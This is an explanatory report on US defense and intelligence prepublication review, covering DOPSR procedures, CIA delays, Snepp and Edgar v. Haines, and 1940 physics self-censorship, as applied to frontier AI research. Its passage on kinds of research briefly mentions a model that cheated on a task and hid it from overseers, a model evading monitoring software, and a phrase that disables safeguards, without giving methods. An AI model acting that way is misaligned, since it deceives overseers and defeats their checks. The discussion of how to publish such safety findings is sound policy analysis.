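# Defense-style prepublication review and frontier AI research

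## What prepublication review is and which AI research it might cover

Prepublication review means that an authority reads a text before it is published and may delay it, change it or forbid it. In the United States, this is done mainly by defense and intelligence agencies, which review the books, speeches and scientific papers of their current and former staff. In December 2026, it became an issue for artificial intelligence. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service, was considering security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research with AI. The NSA was also considering a requirement that it see any significant findings first.

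The immediate cause of the rules under discussion was the discovery of weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, found them separately while testing unreleased models, and the companies announced this jointly on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods unpublished. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, wrote that the rules could become the most significant US controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s. They would extend a system developed for government employees and government secrets to results that private companies produce on their own computers.

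### What a security reviewer looks for

The Department of Defense describes its review as a check that material proposed for release follows national policy and contains no classified, controlled unclassified, export-controlled or operationally sensitive information. The review covers research papers, theses and novels.

Classified information is information the government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. It is graded Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether officials could reasonably expect disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage.

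Controlled unclassified information is one step below classified information. *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (eCFR, 2016) defines it as unclassified information that the government holds, or that someone else holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict. The definition excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and neither received from an agency nor made for one. An AI company's own discovery is therefore not controlled unclassified information, even if it is dangerous.

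Export-controlled technical data is know-how that people may not share with foreigners without permission. Under the arms-export rules in the eCFR, it includes the information needed to design, build, operate or repair a weapon or other defense article. The rules exempt general scientific and mathematical principles of the sort universities teach, and anything already in the public domain.

Security review, unlike peer review, has little to do with a paper's quality. A journal's referees judge whether a paper is sound and worth printing, and an author they turn down can try another journal or post the paper online. A security reviewer's refusal applies to every outlet.

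Testing a model before release also differs from prepublication review, because it examines a working system. A presidential order of June 2, 2026 calls on developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Officials who test a model during that period learn what it can do, but they gain no say over a paper explaining how the company trained it.

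Punishment after disclosure comes once readers already have the text, and the government must then prove its case. Prepublication review still depends on such punishment for enforcement. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Prepublication review can't improve while overclassification surges*, if an author skips review, the government may seize the book's earnings, revoke the author's clearance and possibly prosecute. The research pauses that Reuters described, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made at the NSA's request, come earlier than either review or punishment because they stop the work before there is a text to read.

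### How a researcher becomes bound

Most people who must submit manuscripts to the government for review are bound by an agreement they signed. The Fourth Circuit's *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (2021), a federal appeals ruling on a challenge by five former employees, describes these agreements. Anyone who wants access to intelligence from specially protected sources must agree to submit any later writing, including fiction, that contains such material or may derive from it. This duty continues indefinitely after the job ends. The court compared the process to a funnel, in which much material is submitted but only the passages that really are sensitive should be cut. Employees get access in return, and courts have upheld the agreements largely because employees enter them freely.

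A funding contract can restrict researchers who have never seen classified information. Agencies write handling rules for controlled information into grants and contracts, and a sponsor may also ask for control over what researchers publish. US policy largely exempts fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published, from export controls. The University of Mississippi warns its researchers that a project stops counting as fundamental once the university or its staff accept restrictions on publishing the results. The sponsor can then delay the paper, and the project may also need export licenses that it did not need before, which scientists can easily overlook when they agree to the restrictions.

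The remaining possibility is a law that applies whether or not someone has signed an agreement. A secrecy order, for example, forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application, even if the inventor has never worked for the government. The section of the espionage laws on cryptography makes it a crime to publish certain material about the government's codes and communications, but it does not require anyone to submit a draft for review.

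A company that finds a flaw in an encryption system using its own model and money has usually signed no agreement that covers the finding. The government can ask it to cooperate, as the NSA did, offer it a contract, or look for a law that applies. A clearance requirement would combine the last two, since a general rule would oblige researchers to sign the kind of agreement that government employees sign as a condition of their jobs. That obligation matters legally because the Fourth Circuit stressed that no plaintiff claimed to have signed under coercion. A cryptographer who had to choose between signing and leaving the field could make that claim with some force. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements.

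### Why courts distrust rules that bind everyone

Prior restraint is the legal term for a government ban on speech before it occurs. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *The government's employee-censorship regime has a new challenger*, contrasts it with a penalty after the fact and cites the Supreme Court's view that it is the least tolerable infringement of the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. This hostility has roots in English press licensing. Until 1695, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China recounts in *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, England licensed every printer and press, and nothing could lawfully appear without approval from state or church. A rule that every researcher in a field must submit papers to an agency looks much like that system, more so than an agreement between an employer and its staff does.

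The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), in which the government asked the courts to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of decision-making on Vietnam. The Court refused, repeating that any prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity". Classification alone did not overcome that presumption. The Court's short unsigned opinion was narrower than its reputation suggests, holding only that the government had failed to justify these orders, though Justices Black and Douglas thought the First Amendment left no room for any such orders against the press. The government might succeed with a better-supported request, and it would have a stronger case for blocking instructions for breaking a widely used cipher than for blocking a history of past policy.

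Even a permissible licensing scheme must meet conditions, which FindLaw's *Prior Restraint and the First Amendment* takes from a ruling on film licensing: the government must bear the burden of proof in court, the restraint may last only for a specified brief period, and a judge must be able to review it promptly. Compulsory review of AI papers written outside government would probably have to meet similar conditions.

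### Five kinds of AI research

"AI research" is too broad a heading for deciding what to withhold. The work that might come before a reviewer falls into five kinds:

1. Methods that raise capability. A new training recipe that gets the same performance from half the computing power is an example.
2. Measurements of dangerous capability, such as a trial of how far a model helps a novice to plan the production of a pathogen.
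3. Methods that make models safer. A training technique might teach a model to refuse that novice even when the request comes in disguise.
4. Reports of models misbehaving, for instance an account of a model that cheated on a task and hid the fact from its overseers.
5. Security weaknesses found by or in models. A model may discover a flaw in an encryption algorithm; a researcher may discover a string of words that switches off a model's safeguards.

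Training recipes and similar work are capability research, which improves what AI systems can do. The other four kinds are mostly safety research, which finds, measures or reduces the harm that AI systems may do. The division is not exact because one paper often belongs to several kinds.

A full write-up of the December findings could contain four of the five kinds of research. Anthropic explained that the companies test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, so the work measures dangerous capability. The results were security weaknesses. The unpublished methods are capability research to the extent that they might show another laboratory how to get similar results from its own model. Both companies are also strengthening the safeguards that keep their models from helping with new attacks on cryptography, and whoever designs such a safeguard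 needs some idea of what an attack looks like.

Reports of misbehavior raise a milder form of the same problem. If a model learns to evade the software that monitors it, other researchers can confirm the result only if the paper describes the method in enough detail to repeat it. A reader could use the same detail to train a model to evade monitoring on purpose. The remedy, if there is one, will probably appear in the same paper. A rule that exempted "safety papers" would allow the method to be published, while a rule against describing ways to evade monitoring would also block the remedy. A reviewer therefore has to read the text passage by passage rather than sort papers by title or department.

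One way to split a text is managed access, which means publishing a general account and giving the sensitive details only to vetted people. The government and the companies did roughly this in December. The NSA publicly urged the operators of national security systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and some firms learned more in private. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collected the reactions, including one from Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Prince confirmed that the company had received a briefing and added, "we can't give you all the details yet".

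Managed access suited this case unusually well because defenders could replace the old cipher without knowing how to break it. A laboratory checking whether its own model cheats in the same way as another laboratory's would need the details. Outsiders also have to take the general account on trust. Cryptographers who wanted to judge how urgent the December warning was had no mathematics to examine.

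### Delay, overclassification and leakage

Three measures make it possible to compare systems of review as different as a wartime physics committee and a company's legal department.

Prepublication review adds time between finishing a text and publishing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *How the Biden Administration and Congress Can Fix Prepublication Review*, complains that reviews often take weeks or months, so cleared work comes out long after the debate it was meant to join. Official targets are shorter; the NSA, for example, aims to finish in 25 days. Timothy Edgar, a former intelligence official and the lead plaintiff in the 2021 case, alleged that the prospect of review had stopped him from writing certain pieces at all, an effect that review times don't capture. Delay matters more in a fast-moving field. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese AI models trail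 American ones by only 90 days, and a review that met the NSA's target would take more than a quarter of that time.

Overclassification means restricting information that would do no real harm if released, or restricting it after the potential harm has passed. The historian Richard Immerman, another of the plaintiffs, submitted a book on the CIA in January 2013 and got it back in July with cuts. After an appeal, roughly 80 percent of the removed material was restored in the published version, by his account. Authors who appeal probably have the strongest grounds for doing so, so the figure can't be generalized to the average manuscript, but it does show that a first review can remove much more than is upheld on appeal. The Federation of American Scientists points to a principle in the presidential order on classification that no information may stay classified indefinitely. Under the Pentagon's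 rules, however, classified information that has appeared in a newspaper remains classified until an authorized official declassifies it, so an author may have to cut a fact that any reader can look up.

Leakage occurs when restricted knowledge reaches the people it was kept from, through theft, disclosure or inference. Inference is the hardest to prevent because useful warnings contain clues. Prince advised readers to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families of older public-key encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the government's new post-quantum standards were unaffected and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics. Defenders needed this information, but an attacker could also use it to decide where to start looking.

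Secrecy can also fail without a leak, through independent rediscovery, when someone with no access to the withheld result finds it too. The likely date of rediscovery limits how much time withholding can gain. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, although they have not disclosed whether these were the same ones, and they conceded in a joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Once a hostile government has found a flaw, secrecy no longer protects anyone from that government. Secrecy may still keep the method from less capable attackers, but it also denies the method to researchers who could be working on a defense.

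## How the Pentagon and the CIA clear writing for publication

The Pentagon has one set of rules for papers its people write as part of their jobs and another for what they write on their own. An Army engineer's conference paper about work done at an Army laboratory is official. The engineer's blog post or novel is private, and so is a memoir written in retirement.

An official paper has to pass both a security review and a policy review. Security review, as the Department of Defense's *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014) defines it, protects classified information, controlled unclassified information, and unclassified details that could expose a secret when combined. Policy review checks for conflicts with the established policies and programs of the department or the government. A paper without secrets could still fail, for example for describing a weapon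 as unworkable while the department was asking Congress to fund it.

In November 2024, the Pentagon narrowed its review of private writing to security alone. The temporary order that made this change, the Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024), also known as Directive-type Memorandum 24-005, acknowledges that current and former personnel have a constitutional right to express themselves as private citizens. Reviewers may require authors to cut classified information, information protected by law or regulation, and anything they agreed in a nondisclosure agreement to withhold. Reviewers may also require cuts to information that poses an "identifiable and describable risk to national security", even if no one has marked it as sensitive. That last ground could cover many technical details, though the department has to be able to describe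 the harm.

Both sets of rules define the department's information broadly. The Department of Defense's *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019) includes any information the department holds, any information related to what it holds, and anything its personnel learned through their duties or position, so an engineer's discovery at work is official information as soon as it is made.

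Students and teachers at military academies and universities have more freedom. They do not have to submit work for review if it stays inside the institution. If they want to publish, the department will clear a paper that disagrees with official policy, provided the paper describes the policy accurately, discloses nothing classified or controlled, and does not jeopardize the department's interests. The last condition is vague enough that the department could use it to reject some papers that meet the other two.

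### One paper's route through the Pentagon

Suppose an engineer at an Army laboratory has written a paper on detecting tampering in battlefield radio software. The work is unclassified, and the engineer wants to present it at a civilian conference.

Current employees start with their local public affairs office or security manager, according to guidance on DVIDS, the military's media service. Before anything goes to the Pentagon, the engineer's own organization must check that the paper reflects its policy position, contains nothing that needs withholding, reveals nothing useful about operations, and would still be safe if a reader combined it with public data. At the National Defense University (NDU), this internal stage usually takes two or three working days. For work published outside the university, NDU also asks authors to find two expert colleagues with security clearances, who certify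 by email that the text contains nothing classified and does not misrepresent the administration's policy.

Many papers need no review beyond the military service or agency, whose head may clear anything outside six listed categories. The head may delegate that decision to the lowest level competent to judge the contents. The six categories include subjects of national or international interest, matters that affect foreign relations, and technical data that may be "militarily critical" and whose permitted audience nobody has yet decided. The definition of militarily critical covers communications and computer security, so the radio paper needs higher review.

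A Pentagon manuscript goes to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR), which runs the process for the whole department. Someone in the author's chain of command must sign the request form, and DOPSR rejects forms that authors have signed themselves. The office reads only full and final texts and may send back drafts and outlines unread, so an author learns what is unpublishable only after finishing the work. An abstract that will appear ahead of the paper needs its own clearance, and the full text must still be cleared separately. A scientist whose conference selects papers by abstract therefore has to go through review twice.

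For conference papers, reviewers also consider who sponsors the meeting, where it takes place and who may attend. Under the Department of Defense's *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016), approval can depend as much on the audience as on the content. An engineer may not present export-controlled data in an open session, but may be able to present it in a closed session that admits only eligible people, such as Americans and Canadians who have signed an agreement on handling the data, or foreigners covered by an export license. This early form of managed access gives reviewers an option between full publication and none.

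DOPSR then sends the paper to every office with a stake in its subject. For a paper on radio software, these might include the Army's communications specialists and the NSA, which helps to protect government networks. According to the Department of Defense, the time a review takes depends partly on the number of these offices and on the length and complexity of the text. Referral can be slow even when nobody objects. The Black Vault's *New Documents Detail Slow Multi Agency Vetting of Skinwalkers at the Pentagon* describes records about the review of a book on a government UFO program. DOPSR sent the book to the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security. All three cleared it, but the review took more than a year. The authors submitted the book in March 2020, so the pandemic may explain part of the delay.

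The engineer eventually receives one of four decisions:

- "Cleared" means that the paper may appear, perhaps with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own.
- "Cleared with recommendations" means that the reviewers suggest changes which the author is free to ignore.
- "Cleared as amended" makes the changes binding. The reviewers mark what must go, offer substitute wording where they can, and occasionally add words of their own. The clearance is void if the author does not adopt them.
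- "Not cleared" means that the author may not release the paper.

An author has 60 days to file a written appeal of a decision on an official paper. The department's director of administration and management makes the final ruling.

Private authors who object to a DOPSR decision can ask the office to reconsider within 30 days, and they can appeal within 60 days to a senior defense intelligence official responsible for counterintelligence and security. They need that official's decision before they can go to court. At both stages, the author must identify the disputed passage and produce evidence that the government has officially acknowledged, released or properly declassified the information. A list of publications containing the same information is not enough on its own.

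That rule is harder on scientists than on memoirists. A historian who wants to mention a covert operation can sometimes find a declassified cable about it, but governments seldom confirm that a technique works, so an engineer usually has no official document to cite even when a foreign laboratory has already published the method. Independent rediscovery is therefore not enough to get a cut restored.

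### Deadlines and what happens when reviewers miss them

The 2024 memorandum lengthened the notice that private authors must give. The table shows the required notice in working days before the planned publication or event.

| Kind of text | 2014 instruction | 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and briefings | 5 | 5 |
| Papers and articles | 10 | 15 |
| Technical papers | 15 | 20 |
| Books | 30 | 120 |

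The 2014 figures still apply to official papers, although NDU tells its authors that DOPSR wants 15 to 20 days for technical papers. The fourfold increase for books probably reflects how long reviews were already taking. DOPSR warns on its website that book-length manuscripts take several months to review and advises authors not to commit to a publishing date first.

These time limits are stricter for the author than for the office. DOPSR may return a late submission unread, but its reviewers have only a target, which they may miss because of complexity, referrals, staff shortages or other work. Silence does not count as clearance, so an engineer who has heard nothing by the morning of the conference still may not give the talk.

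The memorandum puts some pressure on slow reviewers. If an office expects to need more than 120 business days, a colonel or a civilian of similar rank must explain the delay in writing by day 100. To go beyond 180 days, the office needs a general or a senior civilian executive to approve an extension by day 150, with a plan for finishing the review. To go beyond 240 days, or about 48 weeks, someone of that rank must justify the delay to the department's director of administration and management by day 200. DOPSR tells the author about each extension.

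The timetable was evidently designed for books. A technical paper has a target of 20 business days, but nobody has to account for a delay until day 100, when the paper is already 16 weeks late. None of the steps leads to automatic release, only to a more senior person having to sign.

If an author submits a text in good faith and reviewers miss a secret, the department will not take action against the author. This protection lapses if the author has rejected any of the reviewers' recommendations, even the optional ones. A cautious author will accept them all, so reviewers can influence more of a text than they have the power to cut.

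It is not entirely clear which rules now apply to private writing. The memorandum took effect on November 8, 2024 and was due to expire a year later. The department was supposed to replace it and the two older instructions with a single policy by then, but instead extended the memorandum to November 8, 2026, according to the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*, an official list published under the department's new name. A list of new rules from Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon's administrative arm, shows no replacement up to May 7, 2026. The extended expiry date has now passed. Another extension is quite possible, because the department often renews such orders, and one from 2013 had reached its sixth revision by August 2025. If the memorandum has lapsed, the older instructions again govern private authors, with shorter notice periods and no escalation steps.

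### Research that the Pentagon pays for but does not review

Scientists who work for the Pentagon under a grant or contract can publish much more freely than its employees. Papers from unclassified fundamental research are exempt from review unless a law, regulation or presidential order requires it. This exemption follows a 1985 presidential directive. The 2016 instruction on conference papers defines exempt work by the budget line that pays for it and, in some cases, by where it takes place.

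Basic research counts as fundamental whether a university or a company does it. Applied research counts if it takes place on a university campus, unless it is very likely to reveal the performance of military systems, or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defense. The department describes such exceptions as rare, and they apply only if the parties have written the restrictions into the contract or grant. Program managers must decide whether a project is fundamental before they invite bids, so a university can find out what restrictions it would have to accept before it applies.

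Applied research at a company falls outside the definition, but a contractor has to submit conference papers for review only if the contract specifically requires it. If a campus team and a company team did the same applied work with Pentagon money, only the company's paper might need clearance.

Authors who don't have to submit a paper for review may still ask the department for advice. If it has the resources, the department will read the paper and reply either that it has no objection or that publication would not be in the interest of national security, with reasons. An objection "does not legally bar presentation". A company that holds technical data covered by the arms-export rules has more reason to ask, because DOPSR can approve the data for public release under an exemption in those rules, as long as no active defense contract covers the data.

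An AI company could already use this voluntary channel for a paper it was worried about, but finding a qualified reader would be harder. DOPSR coordinates reviews among offices that know their subjects, and it would probably have to refer a paper on a new training method or an attack on a cipher to the NSA or another specialist agency. A busy agency has little reason to hurry a review when the author is free to publish without it.

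### The CIA's growing queue

The CIA requires review of more material than the Pentagon does but has less power to cut it. Its people must submit anything, official or personal, that mentions the agency or concerns intelligence matters on which they had access to classified information. Reviewers are supposed to look only for classified information. Under the regulation summarized in the Fourth Circuit's 2021 ruling, they should generally finish within 30 days, although long or complex texts may take longer.

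Most of what outsiders know about the CIA's performance as a reviewer comes from thousands of pages that the Knight Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained from agencies by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The Knight Institute reported in 2019 that the CIA's Publications Review Board read about 1,000 pages a year when it began in the 1970s and more than 150,000, or about 400 a day, in 2014. The average review took 13 days in 1982. A draft report by the CIA's inspector general, one of the released documents, projected that reviews of book-length manuscripts would take more than a year.

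One of the two figures on time is an average for every kind of submission and the other is a forecast for the slowest kind, so they are not directly comparable. A short article in 2014 may well have come back in a few weeks. The growth in volume is harder to dismiss, and it affected more than speed. The draft report described the board as struggling with timeliness and "to some extent thoroughness/quality". Overloaded reviewers may miss real secrets, and may also cut harmless passages because they lack time to check them.

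Melvin Goodman, who worked at the CIA from 1966 to 1990, submitted nine books to the agency for review. Most reviews took less than two months, but the review of *Whistleblower at the CIA*, a memoir critical of the agency, took eleven months. According to *Edgar v. Haines*, the ACLU's account of a lawsuit Goodman later joined, the CIA then insisted on cutting pages of information that was already public. Goodman believed the changes were meant to spare the agency embarrassment.

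The historian Richard Immerman had a similar experience. He had spent under two years on the staff of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. He submitted his history of the CIA to the director's office, which passed it to the CIA. The CIA's reviewers demanded extensive cuts. The ACLU says all the cuts were to publicly sourced material, some of which the CIA had published itself. No court has tested the plaintiffs' versions of events, though the amount of text Immerman won back on appeal supports his complaint.

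Appeals can also be slow. Michael Richter, a former intelligence officer, appealed the removal of a single sentence, and the appeal appears to have taken more than seven months. He said he knew the information in the sentence only from the *New York Times* website. The CIA had demanded the cut, but Richter could appeal only to the Pentagon, where he had submitted his manuscript. The Pentagon could ask the CIA to reconsider but apparently did not have to.

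Prominent authors have had faster reviews. Hillary Clinton's book took eight weeks, and former FBI director James Comey's took seven. Mark Fallon, a former Navy investigator whose book criticized the use of torture, waited nearly eight months. An official handling Clinton's manuscript warned reviewers that anyone who was late might get a call from a senior figure in the department. So some of the delay in other cases must have come from reviewers' priorities rather than the difficulty of the review.

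Nearly all of this evidence concerns books, mostly memoirs and histories, rather than technical papers. The CIA's page counts do not separate books from papers. The time frames that NDU and other institutions give for technical papers are estimates or requests for advance notice, and there is no record of how often reviewers meet them. There seem to be no public figures on how many technical papers the Pentagon refuses, how much it cuts from the rest, or how often an appeal succeeds. The Knight Institute concluded from its requests that many agencies lack even basic statistics.

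The 2024 memorandum will fill only part of this gap. It requires each part of the Pentagon to send DOPSR a yearly record of the reviews it has handled alone, with dates, referrals, decisions and appeals. The record covers only private writing and does not have to distinguish memoirs from technical papers, and the memorandum does not require anyone to publish it. Nobody outside the government can say whether a physicist's paper clears review faster than a memoir. It may move faster because it is shorter and has fewer anecdotes to dispute, but it may also wait longer for a reviewer with rare expertise.

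### Why the courts have accepted the system

The legal foundation is the Supreme Court's 1980 decision in *Snepp v. United States*. Frank Snepp had agreed when he joined the CIA to submit his writing for review, but later published a book about the agency's activities without doing so. The Court placed the book's profits in a trust for the government. In a footnote, it rejected the argument that the agreement was an unlawful prior restraint. It held that the government has a compelling interest in keeping important secrets and in appearing able to keep them, since foreign intelligence work depends on confidentiality, and that prior review was a reasonable way to protect that interest.

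Under a federal regulation that draws on the case, reproduced by CustomsMobile, failing to submit a text breaches the agreement even if the text turns out to contain nothing classified. Authors must also submit it before showing it to a publisher or an uncleared co-author. This second requirement may be more serious for scientists, because most papers have several authors and circulate as drafts. Losing a security clearance would matter to them, but the financial penalty hardly would, since conference papers earn no royalties.

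In *Edgar v. Haines*, Goodman, Immerman, Fallon and two others challenged the whole prepublication review system at the CIA, the Pentagon, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They argued that it covered too many texts and people, that reviewers applied vague standards, and that there were no binding deadlines. The Fourth Circuit held that the plaintiffs could sue because they had a reasonable fear of censorship, but it rejected all their challenges to the system.

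The judges held that a broad duty to submit writing for review was justified. They accepted the government's central argument that review exists to catch accidental disclosures, and that an author cannot be the only judge of what is dangerous because the agency knows things the author does not. A detail that looks trivial to its author may be revealing to a foreign analyst who can combine it with other information. The court also found the standards for cutting material clear enough, since most of them depend on whether information is classified or controlled.

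The judges also answered the complaint about public information. A reporter who writes that a secret program exists may be guessing, but when a former official repeats the claim, readers take it as confirmation. This is the best argument for cutting something already published in a newspaper, and it applies well to intelligence operations. It is weaker for technical results because anyone with the training can check a proof or repeat an experiment, so the author's former employer adds little to the result's credibility. Official authorship could still reveal that the government takes a technique seriously or uses it in a particular system, but a reviewer could often deal with that by cutting a sentence about the application and leaving the method.

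The court found delay a harder issue. It recognized that a slow review could hold back speech until it interested only historians. But the agencies had target times, and the plaintiffs had identified only a few books whose reviews took longer. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the rules as a whole, those few cases were not enough to win the suit. The ruling leaves open whether an author could win a narrower claim about one unreasonable delay. The Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal.

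The decision is a limited endorsement of prepublication review. The agencies won before trial by arguing that the rules were reasonable on their face, and they did not have to show how many disclosures review had prevented or what harm it had done. The ruling also relied on signed agreements, so it does not show that the same system would be reasonable for scientists who had never asked for access to secrets.

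### The critics and Directive 711

Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, two law professors who filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs' appeal, have made the best-known case for reform. In a passage that Just Security quotes, they argue that the barriers to publication "lead to an impoverished public discourse" on national security. The people with the most direct knowledge of a policy have to wait to publish. The Just Security article adds that some authors give up on the process and publish without review, which makes accidental disclosure more likely.

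The Knight Institute argues that review can only prevent mistakes, because someone who means to leak a secret will not submit the manuscript first. In 2022 it proposed that agencies stop requiring review for people who never had access to the most closely guarded intelligence, or who left government more than ten years earlier. Reviewers would have three days for texts under 1,500 words, 14 days for texts up to 10,000 words and 30 days for anything longer. Most technical papers would fall within the 14-day limit, which is shorter than the Pentagon's four weeks.

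The case for the ten-year cutoff depends on most secrets losing their value with time. Diplomatic plans and staff movements probably do, but a weapon design or a weakness in a widely used cipher can stay dangerous for much longer. A technical field might therefore need a cutoff based on the subject rather than on when the author left the job.

In May 2017 the House and Senate intelligence committees had already told the director of national intelligence to write a common policy by October 2018. The policy had to specify who must submit work and what kinds, require timely answers, set rules for referrals between agencies, and provide prompt, transparent appeals. The resulting policy, Intelligence Community Directive 711, came out on July 12, 2024, almost six years late.

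The directive's effects on authors depend on how each agency carries it out. In its memorandum, issued four months later, the Pentagon told its components to align their procedures with the directive where it applied to them. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) cites the directive as the basis for its own submission rule. In its *PrePublication Review* procedure, the DIA promises to acknowledge a submission within five business days and to report on progress every 30. It estimates that review will take up to 20 business days for technical items and 30 to 90 for longer or more complex texts. The agency reviews its official products first, so a former employee's paper may have to wait.

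An author at either agency now has a better idea of what to expect than Goodman or Immerman did, but some of the old complaints remain. The duty to submit still lasts for life. The Pentagon's memorandum gives authors 60 days to appeal but sets no time limit for deciding the appeal, and it does not require DOPSR to tell authors which other agencies have their text. The Knight Institute had proposed that an agency that missed its deadline should lose the right to punish the author for publishing, but neither the Pentagon nor the DIA has adopted this rule.

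## Nuclear physics: wartime silence and information that is secret from birth

People who submit manuscripts to the Pentagon or the CIA have usually signed an agreement to do so. The American physicists who studied uranium in 1940 had signed no such agreement, yet they let a committee of colleagues decide which of their papers would appear. In 1946 Congress passed a law that can make a private person's discovery secret as soon as it exists. Both applied to people in roughly the same position as an AI company that discovers something dangerous using its own staff and money.

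### Szilard's appeal and the French reply

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off others. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, much as secrecy orders later did in the United States. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

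News that uranium atoms could split reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible if each split, or fission, released enough neutrons to cause more than one further split. On February 2, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was studying the question. He suggested that physicists might have to withhold such results, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his fission work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

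Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing independently and sent their papers to the *Physical Review*. Germany had just occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard pressed to delay publication. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the journal to hold the papers. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself.

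Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Authors would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately, a form of managed access with whole laboratories as the vetted readers. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

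Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy in principle and also had practical objections. His group doubted that every laboratory would follow a plan that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result. Joliot-Curie cabled back that his opinion was "to publish now".

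On April 22, the French reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so a chain reaction looked easier than it was. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted similar letters in the Soviet Union. A single refusal had defeated the plan, even though nearly every laboratory that Szilard's group approached had agreed to delay publication.

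### The reference committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans mostly kept publishing. In February 1940 Szilard (1940) sent the *Physical Review* a manuscript and asked the editor, John Tate, to have the printers hold it until they received a telegram from him. According to Weart, a paper Szilard withheld that month contained calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis already in proof. He thought young physicists should receive extra pay for such sacrifices and raised the idea with the government's uranium committee. His only answer on secrecy came from an admiral at one of the committee's meetings, who said the scientists might censor themselves.

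They did so that summer, after a letter in the *Physical Review* of June 15 alarmed physicists as far away as Britain. In it, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons turned into a new element, neptunium. Weeks earlier, Louis Turner at Princeton had predicted that the same process would lead to a further element that could itself split. This was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner had agreed to withhold his paper, but McMillan and Abelson saw no connection between their work and fission. Their mistake supports the Fourth Circuit's later view that authors can't be the only judges of what is dangerous.

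Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, a scientific body outside the government. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, describes how the resulting Reference Committee worked. The committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit led its six-member subcommittee on uranium. A journal editor unsure whether to publish a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through the main committee's chairman. Breit usually circulated it to the other members and then told the editor their decision. The subcommittee let some papers through as harmless, while sensitive ones went only to a limited number of researchers.

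No law backed these decisions, but editors and authors followed them. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement very successful, though neither it nor Weart says how many papers the committee read or stopped. The committee was the main means of censorship only briefly. New cases soon fell almost to zero because most American physicists had joined secret war projects and no longer wrote papers for journals. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little nonsecret research to print that it went from two issues a month to one.

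To protect authors' credit, Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. After the discovery of plutonium in December 1940, Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, according to Inference (2021). According to APS News (2024), a 1946 request to release withheld research reported that the army itself wanted to relax the wartime restrictions.

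Those scientists waited about five years for public credit. The delay was bearable partly because they had war work to do, their competitors were also silent, and they could expect the restrictions to loosen when the war ended. If a similar committee withheld an AI researcher's paper, the researcher would have no comparable event after which to expect its release.

### Did silence about graphite mislead Germany?

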